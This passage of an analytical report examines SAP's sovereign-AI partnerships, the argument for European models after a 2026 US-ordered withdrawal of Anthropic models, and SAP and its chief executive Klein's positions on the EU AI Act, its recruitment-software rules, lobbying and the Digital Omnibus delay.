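SAP has followed Klein's approach by combining models from several countries with data centres and operators under local control. In September 2025 it announced OpenAI for Germany, a service for public employees. OpenAI (2025) said SAP planned to expand its subsidiary Delos Cloud's infrastructure in Germany to 4,000 AI chips. By comparison, the Schwarz Group is building a data centre in Germany with room for 100,000 chips.

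Two months later SAP announced the EU AI Cloud, which brings its sovereign cloud and AI products together under one name. Customers can choose how much control to pay for, from hosting on a selected outside cloud to hosting on machines on their own premises.

| Product or partnership | Models | Operation | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral and Capgemini | Mistral | AI and cloud products for defence, the public sector and other regulated customers | Expanded since June 2025 |
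| OpenAI for Germany | OpenAI | Delos Cloud in Germany, on Microsoft technology | September 2025; launch planned for 2026 |
| EU AI Cloud | Cohere, Mistral, OpenAI and others | SAP's data centres, the customer's own site or selected outside clouds | November 2025 |
| Cohere in Canada | Cohere's North platform for agents | SAP's sovereign cloud in Canada | February 2026 |

Operating OpenAI for Germany locally can make it harder for foreign authorities to reach the data, but the service still depends on OpenAI for its model and on Microsoft for its cloud technology. A Mistral model on a customer's own machines avoids both dependencies.

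### The case for European models

Aiman Ezzat, chief executive of SAP's partner Capgemini, agrees with Klein that Europe cannot own every layer of its technology, but he considers European models "central to sovereignty". He told Klein that if the most advanced models all come from abroad, European companies and governments will depend on foreigners for something they increasingly need to make decisions. Agents make this dependence more serious, because a company whose agents approve payments and direct other systems has to ask who controls those decisions, as well as where its data is.

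Mistral responds by publishing the weights of many of its models, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. A customer can download them, adapt the model and run it offline. No government can easily withdraw a copy already on a customer's machines. Chinese companies also publish weights, but some customers will not use Chinese models. In *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers*, Goldman (2026) reports concerns that these models favour views acceptable to the Chinese government.

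Supporters of European computing also argue that industry needs it nearby. Roland Busch, chief executive of Siemens, said at Davos that the United States was building far more data centres than Europe and that local companies needed the computers running their AI to be closer. Europe could aim for enough capacity to train some good models and run them for its most important services. That would not require matching American spending, since Evans's $100 billion a year is the cost of copying the American cloud providers.

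Klein's own example of DeepSeek could also be used to argue for European models. If DeepSeek could train a strong model cheaply, a European company might be able to do the same. The low training costs that weaken the argument for huge data centres also make it harder to argue that Europe cannot afford its own models. Some European companies are willing to pay for them. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-production machines, led a funding round of about $2 billion in Mistral in 2025 and agreed to use Mistral's models in its products and research.

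SAP's own choices suggest that models are not yet commodities. In May 2026 it announced that Anthropic's Claude would be the main reasoning engine of the Business AI Platform, according to Brandsit's *SAP is under pressure*. If models were equally good and interchangeable, SAP would have had little reason to give one such a prominent role. Klein may be right about routine work such as sorting invoices, for which many models are good enough, but the differences still seem to matter for agents that plan and carry out long tasks.

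### The withdrawal of June 2026

Within weeks of that announcement, on 12 June, the United States Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, although the executive order behind its testing framework disclaims one.

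There are no known reports that the withdrawal interrupted SAP's products or its European customers' work, and Klein does not appear to have commented on it publicly. The withdrawal matters to Europe mainly as a precedent.

Klein defines sovereignty mainly as control of data, which offers no protection against such an order. A company could keep all its records in Germany, under German law and with its own encryption keys, and still lose the model its agents use. European data centres would not help either if they ran only American models that the supplier could switch off. The episode therefore supports the case for European models, especially those with published weights, more than the case for building data centres.

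European models would still depend on the United States in other ways. Mistral and Cohere need advanced chips, and Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Goldman cites, points out that American and Chinese supply chains control much of the world's access to AI computing. But chips already in a European data centre keep working if new deliveries stop, so a cut in supply would hurt gradually, whereas withdrawing a model can stop an agent the same day.

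Klein could reply that SAP's customers can choose from more than 70 models and that Anthropic withdrew only two. A company could switch to an older or cheaper model for a few weeks, and many finance tasks would hardly suffer. This is a good defence if the interruption is short. In a longer one, customers would have to retest their agents, because a new model may misinterpret instructions or call the wrong function where the old one did not. A ban on all leading American models would leave SAP relying on companies such as Mistral, so its strategy works best if someone else has already paid to build a strong European alternative.

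In October 2026 Dominik Asam, SAP's chief financial officer, told Reuters that export controls and the European debate about sovereignty were influencing which models customers would accept. He said some American customers might rule out Chinese models, and a large defence ministry would judge the risks differently from a small business. EconoTimes' *SAP Clients Weigh AI Model Origins as Governance Questions Grow* also reports that SAP had recently signed agreements with government bodies and defence contractors, and that Asam wanted models from regions including Europe and Canada. SAP contributes a small share of the funding for such models through its stake in Cohere, but most of the money is coming from the Schwarz Group and other investors.

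## Klein and SAP on the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act became law on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. It applies to any company that sells or uses AI in the European Union, wherever the company is based. SAP's American competitors therefore have to follow the same rules when they sell to European customers.

A company's duties under the Act depend mainly on what its AI is for. The Act bans a few uses, such as inferring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. AI for certain listed uses, including recruitment, education and credit, counts as high-risk, and companies may sell it only if they meet strict requirements. Chatbot makers must ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine. The Act imposes almost no duties for an agent that compares invoices with orders.

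The Act places the most duties on the supplier of an AI system, which it calls the "provider", and fewer on the company that uses it, the "deployer". SAP is the provider of Joule, and its customers are deployers. Dobler (2026), in *Was gilt ab 2. August für Joule-Nutzer nach KI-Verordnung?*, reminded those customers that they would have duties of their own from 2 August. If SAP sold Joule for general office work and a customer set it up to rank job applicants, the customer would generally become the provider of a high-risk system and take on a provider's duties.

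Makers of general-purpose models have separate duties that apply however customers use the models. They must document each model, summarise its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Makers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. These duties fall mainly on SAP's suppliers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. SAP's own model for tables, SAP-RPT-1, is probably not covered, because the Commission's guidelines are aimed at models that generate language, images or video.

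### Software that ranks job applicants

SAP sells recruitment software, and in 2025 it bought SmartRecruiters, a specialist in the field. An employer that receives 800 applications for 100 interview places might use software to score each CV and rank the applicants. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

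An exemption covers minor tasks, such as removing duplicate applications. It never covers software that profiles people, which means using personal data to assess things like their ability or reliability. The ranking software is therefore high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final choice.

Before selling the software, the supplier has to work out how it could harm applicants and reduce those risks. It must check that its training and test data represent the people the software will assess, and check them for bias. If half the 800 applicants are women, on average as qualified as the men, and the software's top 100 contains 70 men and 30 women, a man's chance of an interview is 17.5% and a woman's is 7.5%. The Act does not say how large a gap is acceptable, but the supplier has to look for such gaps and take suitable steps to prevent them. Testing for ethnic bias may require data on ethnicity,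 which data protection law normally prohibits using, but the Act permits this where strictly necessary.

The supplier must also write technical documentation that covers the design, the data, the tests and the known limits, and keep it for ten years. The software must log its operation automatically so that someone can later trace how it produced a ranking. In the instructions, the supplier must state how accurate the software is and for which groups it works less well.

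The system must be designed for human oversight, so that a recruiter can understand what the score means, disregard it and stop the system. The supplier also has to guard against people's tendency to trust a machine too readily. Showing only the top 100 names would make this difficult, because the recruiter would never see whom the software had passed over.

For recruitment software, the supplier carries out the final check without an outside inspector. It then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. The employer must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the software, keep the records for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the software. A rejected applicant can ask what part the software played in the decision. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.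 For SAP, 3% of revenue is more than €1 billion.

### What Klein has said

In early October 2024, Klein told the Financial Times that he was "totally against regulating the technology". In the text Thakur reproduces in *SAP Chief warns EU against over-regulating Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that Europe would be at a massive disadvantage if American companies could test their models more freely and use data that European rules put out of reach. His alternative was "Don't regulate the technology. Regulate the outcome." Digi.no's *SAP-sjefen advarer EU mot overregulering av KI* (2024) reported the same argument on 1 October.

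The AI Act caused only part of the problem he described. It exempts research and testing before a product goes on sale, although trials on real job applicants would still need safeguards. Limits on training data come largely from data protection and copyright law.

On 22 October Klein asked on CNBC how European start-ups could compete with companies in the United States and Asia if only Europe regulated AI, according to NBC DFW's *SAP boss warns against regulating AI*. He also called for a common European approach to energy and digitisation, and for less regulation overall. The point about start-ups is stronger than the one about testing. A young company usually finds its first customers at home, so a European one may have to pay for documentation and testing before it has much revenue, while an American one can grow first and comply later. SAP, which was spending €2 billion a year on AI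 at the time, can bear the cost much more easily.

In July 2025 Klein and Roland Busch of Siemens gave a joint interview to the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung. Both wanted the EU to revise the AI Act, but Busch made the harshest remarks. He blamed the Act for Europe's falling behind and called the Data Act "toxic" for digital business models. The Data Act governs who may use the data that connected products and cloud services hold. Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP* reports that Klein mainly argued against copying American spending on infrastructure and wanted Europe to reform its data rules first.

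At the Reuters NEXT conference in December 2025, Klein asked for lighter rules and a more unified European market. These goals can conflict. The AI Act is an EU regulation, so the same text applies directly in every member state. Without it, governments could have written 27 different laws. A company that wants a single market has a reason to want such a regulation, even if it dislikes its contents.

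### Would a rule on outcomes be different?

Klein contrasts regulating technology with regulating outcomes, but most of the Act regulates uses instead. It imposes almost no duties on using a language model to sort invoices, but many on using the same model to rank job applicants. Only the rules for general-purpose models apply to the technology itself, and they affect SAP's suppliers more than SAP.

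In his reported remarks, Klein does not say what an outcome rule would contain. The obvious version would let companies build AI as they like but hold them responsible if it caused harm, for instance by unfairly rejecting women. For a company whose software works well, this would be cheaper than the Act, which requires the same paperwork whether a product is good or bad. It would also avoid a weakness of the Act, which is that a supplier can complete every document and still sell software that discriminates.

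Rejected applicants rarely know why they failed. To prove unfair treatment, they or a court would need the software's records, its test results and a comparison with other applicants. An outcome rule would be hard to enforce if no one had kept these, so a workable one would probably bring back much of the Act's record-keeping and testing. The main difference would be that the Act requires the supplier to look for bias before the first applicant uses the system, whereas an outcome rule starts to work after people have lost a chance of a job.

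The United States relies more on the second method. In Mobley v. Workday, filed in 2023, a job applicant alleged that screening tools made by Workday, a competitor of SAP in personnel software, had discriminated against him. A federal judge did not allow the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants until May 2025. Workday denies discrimination. Under such a system, a supplier avoids the paperwork but may face years of litigation and unpredictable costs.

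The proposed AI Liability Directive was closer to Klein's idea. It would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. SAP listed the directive among the laws it lobbied on, without giving its position.

### The evidence of harm to SAP

None of the Act's duties applied when Klein first criticised it in October 2024. The bans and the AI literacy requirement for staff took effect in February 2025, and the high-risk requirements have not yet taken effect. Any harm to SAP so far must have come from preparing for the law or from uncertainty about it.

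In his reported remarks from 2024 and 2025, Klein named no SAP product that the Act had delayed or kept out of Europe. The Financial Times mentioned that Meta and Apple had held back AI products there, but Apple had blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology platforms. SAP may have dropped or slowed projects without announcing it, but a claim of serious competitive harm needs at least one example or an estimate of costs, and Klein gave neither in those interviews.

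The Act's drafters justified the strict rules for recruitment software on the grounds that it can affect people's careers and livelihoods and repeat old patterns of discrimination. This is a reasonable concern about software in particular, because one faulty product can treat applicants to hundreds of employers in the same unfair way. The drafters also expected trust to help companies sell AI. That is harder to confirm, though it should suit SAP, whose customers include banks and public authorities that want evidence before they let an agent handle their records.

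### What SAP has asked for in private

SAP's entries in the lobby registers are much milder than Klein's interviews. In June 2024, SAP said it wanted Germany to clear up ambiguities in the Act and add no duties of its own, according to the Lobbyregister's *AI Act der Europäischen Union* (2024). In the September 2026 entry, the Lobbyregister's *SAP SE* (2026), SAP keeps those aims for the German law that implements the Act. It also asks for a risk-based approach and a sensible division of responsibility among model makers, suppliers of AI systems and users.

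The last request matters because SAP builds Joule on other companies' models and would want a model's maker to share responsibility for any hidden flaw. The entry contains no request for the outcome rule that Klein proposed, and it supports a risk-based approach, which is the principle behind the Act.

SAP reported spending just under €1.6 million on lobbying in Germany in 2025. The total covered 26 policy areas, from tax to defence, so the amount spent on AI is unknown. SAP named 29 people as lobbyists, among them Klein, four other Executive Board members and a former parliamentary state secretary at the research ministry. The company belongs to 49 associations, including the digital industry association Bitkom and business groups close to the CDU, the SPD and the Greens. It uploaded two position papers in June 2026, but one was about cybersecurity rules for products and the other about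 telecommunications.

The most recent detailed figures for SAP's lobbying in Brussels are from 2023. LobbyFacts' *SAP*, which uses data from the EU Transparency Register, gives spending of €400,000 to €499,999 for that year and the equivalent of about seven full-time lobbyists. It lists 44 meetings since late 2014 with commissioners, their close advisers or heads of department. Several touched on AI, but only one was specifically about the Act, a video call on 7 September 2023 with an adviser to Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market. The list leaves out meetings with more junior officials and members of the European Parliament, and does not record what SAP asked for on the call.

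SAP also had three opportunities to take a public position alongside other companies.

| Initiative | SAP | Aleph Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Pact (September 2024) | Signed | Signed |
| "Stop the Clock" letter (July 2025) | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) | Not on the list of signatories | Signed |

The AI Pact is a set of voluntary pledges to prepare for the Act, for example by identifying which of a company's systems are likely to be high-risk. Heise's *Preparing for AI Act* named SAP and Aleph Alpha among the first signatories, and the European Commission still lists both. SAP promised to prepare for the law about a week before its chief executive criticised it in the Financial Times. A company can oppose a law and still prepare to obey it, and the pledges are not legally binding.

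The "Stop the Clock" letter asked for a two-year delay. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* lists Airbus, Mercedes-Benz, Mistral and SAP's competitor Celonis among the signatories. The German Startup Association, to which SAP belongs, also signed. Busch told the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung that he had refused to sign a letter seeking a delay because it did not go far enough. Business Today's *Siemens And SAP Chiefs Slam EU AI Laws For Hampering Innovation* attributes that letter to companies such as Alphabet and Meta, neither of which signed "Stop the Clock", so Busch may have meant a different letter. His explanation should not be taken as Klein's.

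SAP's absence from the code of practice's signatories is probably weak evidence of its views. The code helps makers of general-purpose models show that they comply with the Act, and SAP mostly uses models made by others. ServiceNow, a rival in business software that also trains its own language models, signed the code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

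### Aleph Alpha and the rules for models

SAP became a shareholder in Aleph Alpha in July 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act. That November, Germany, France and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, then the usual name for general-purpose models, and proposed codes of conduct instead. Press reports linked their position to lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which feared that the rules would put them at a disadvantage to larger American competitors. The final Act still contained binding duties.

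SAP's shareholding in Aleph Alpha does not show that it supported this campaign. The two companies' interests partly conflicted, because light rules for model makers could leave more of the compliance work to companies that build products on those models, such as SAP.

Aleph Alpha later became more cooperative. It helped draft the code of practice at the invitation of the EU's AI Office, and wrote in *A Signature and a Stance* that "progress does not come from resisting rules". By then it had less to lose, because it had stopped trying to build the most advanced models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models*, reported that it would accept the chapters on transparency and copyright but not the one on the risks of those models.

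### The Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They depend on technical standards that tell suppliers how to do things such as test for bias or measure accuracy, and those standards were late. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would simplify several technology laws and delay the rules for uses such as recruitment until December 2027 at the latest.

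SAP registered the Omnibus as a lobbying subject in Germany on 26 February 2026. Its Lobbyregister entry, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), describes the proposal but makes no demand. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association to which SAP belongs, made the clearest request from SAP's side of the debate. Its *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) asked lawmakers to settle the delay first and then examine whether the Act worked in practice. SAP may well agree, but an association's paper does not establish each member's position.

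Civil society groups had opposed a delay before the Commission proposed one. About 40 organisations, including Amnesty International and the European consumer association BEUC, signed the 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). The signatories saw no credible evidence that the law needed weakening, and argued that industry was mainly responsible for the late standards and was now using their lateness as an excuse. In October the Civil Liberties Union for Europe repeated the call in *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025).

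The criticism of industry may be justified, but a supplier that wanted to comply in August 2026 still had no finished standard to follow. The delay helps that supplier. It also leaves job applicants without the Act's main protections until December 2027, although discrimination and data protection law still covers them.

The EU published the final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in its Official Journal on 24 July 2026, and it took effect three days later. According to its preamble, compliance had become more burdensome than expected because the standards were late and there were delays in setting up national authorities. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* sets out the new dates.

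| Duty | Original date | Date now | Relevance to SAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules for listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Recruitment and staff evaluation software |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Mainly customers that make such products |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | Joule |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Probably some of the text Joule writes |
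| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | SAP's model suppliers |

SAP gained 16 months for its recruitment software. A softer rule on training may also help its customers. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they must take measures to support that knowledge. Other relief, such as simpler documentation, is for companies far smaller than SAP.

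Parliament and the member states rejected one of the Commission's larger concessions, so a supplier that decides its product is exempt from the high-risk rules still has to register it, though with a shorter form. Campaigners had defended registration during the negotiations in Amnesty International's *Open Letter*. Without it, the public and regulators would find it much harder to discover which companies had exempted themselves.

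The Omnibus left the Act's risk classes in place, so Klein did not get the change of approach he had argued for. One amendment also conflicts with his wish for a more unified market. The EU's AI Office now has sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for AI systems whose supplier also made the underlying model. OpenAI and Google can therefore deal with one European supervisor for assistants built on their own models. Joule runs on other companies' models, so SAP remains under national authorities, which may interpret the same rule differently.

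The new deadline could also matter less for older products, because a high-risk system already on the market before 2 December 2027 can stay there without meeting the new requirements unless its design changes significantly. SAP updates its cloud software continually, and a major change to how the software ranks applicants would end the exemption. An employer buying SAP's recruitment software in 2027 would therefore need to ask whether SAP intends to meet the full requirements anyway or rely on the exemption for as long as it can.
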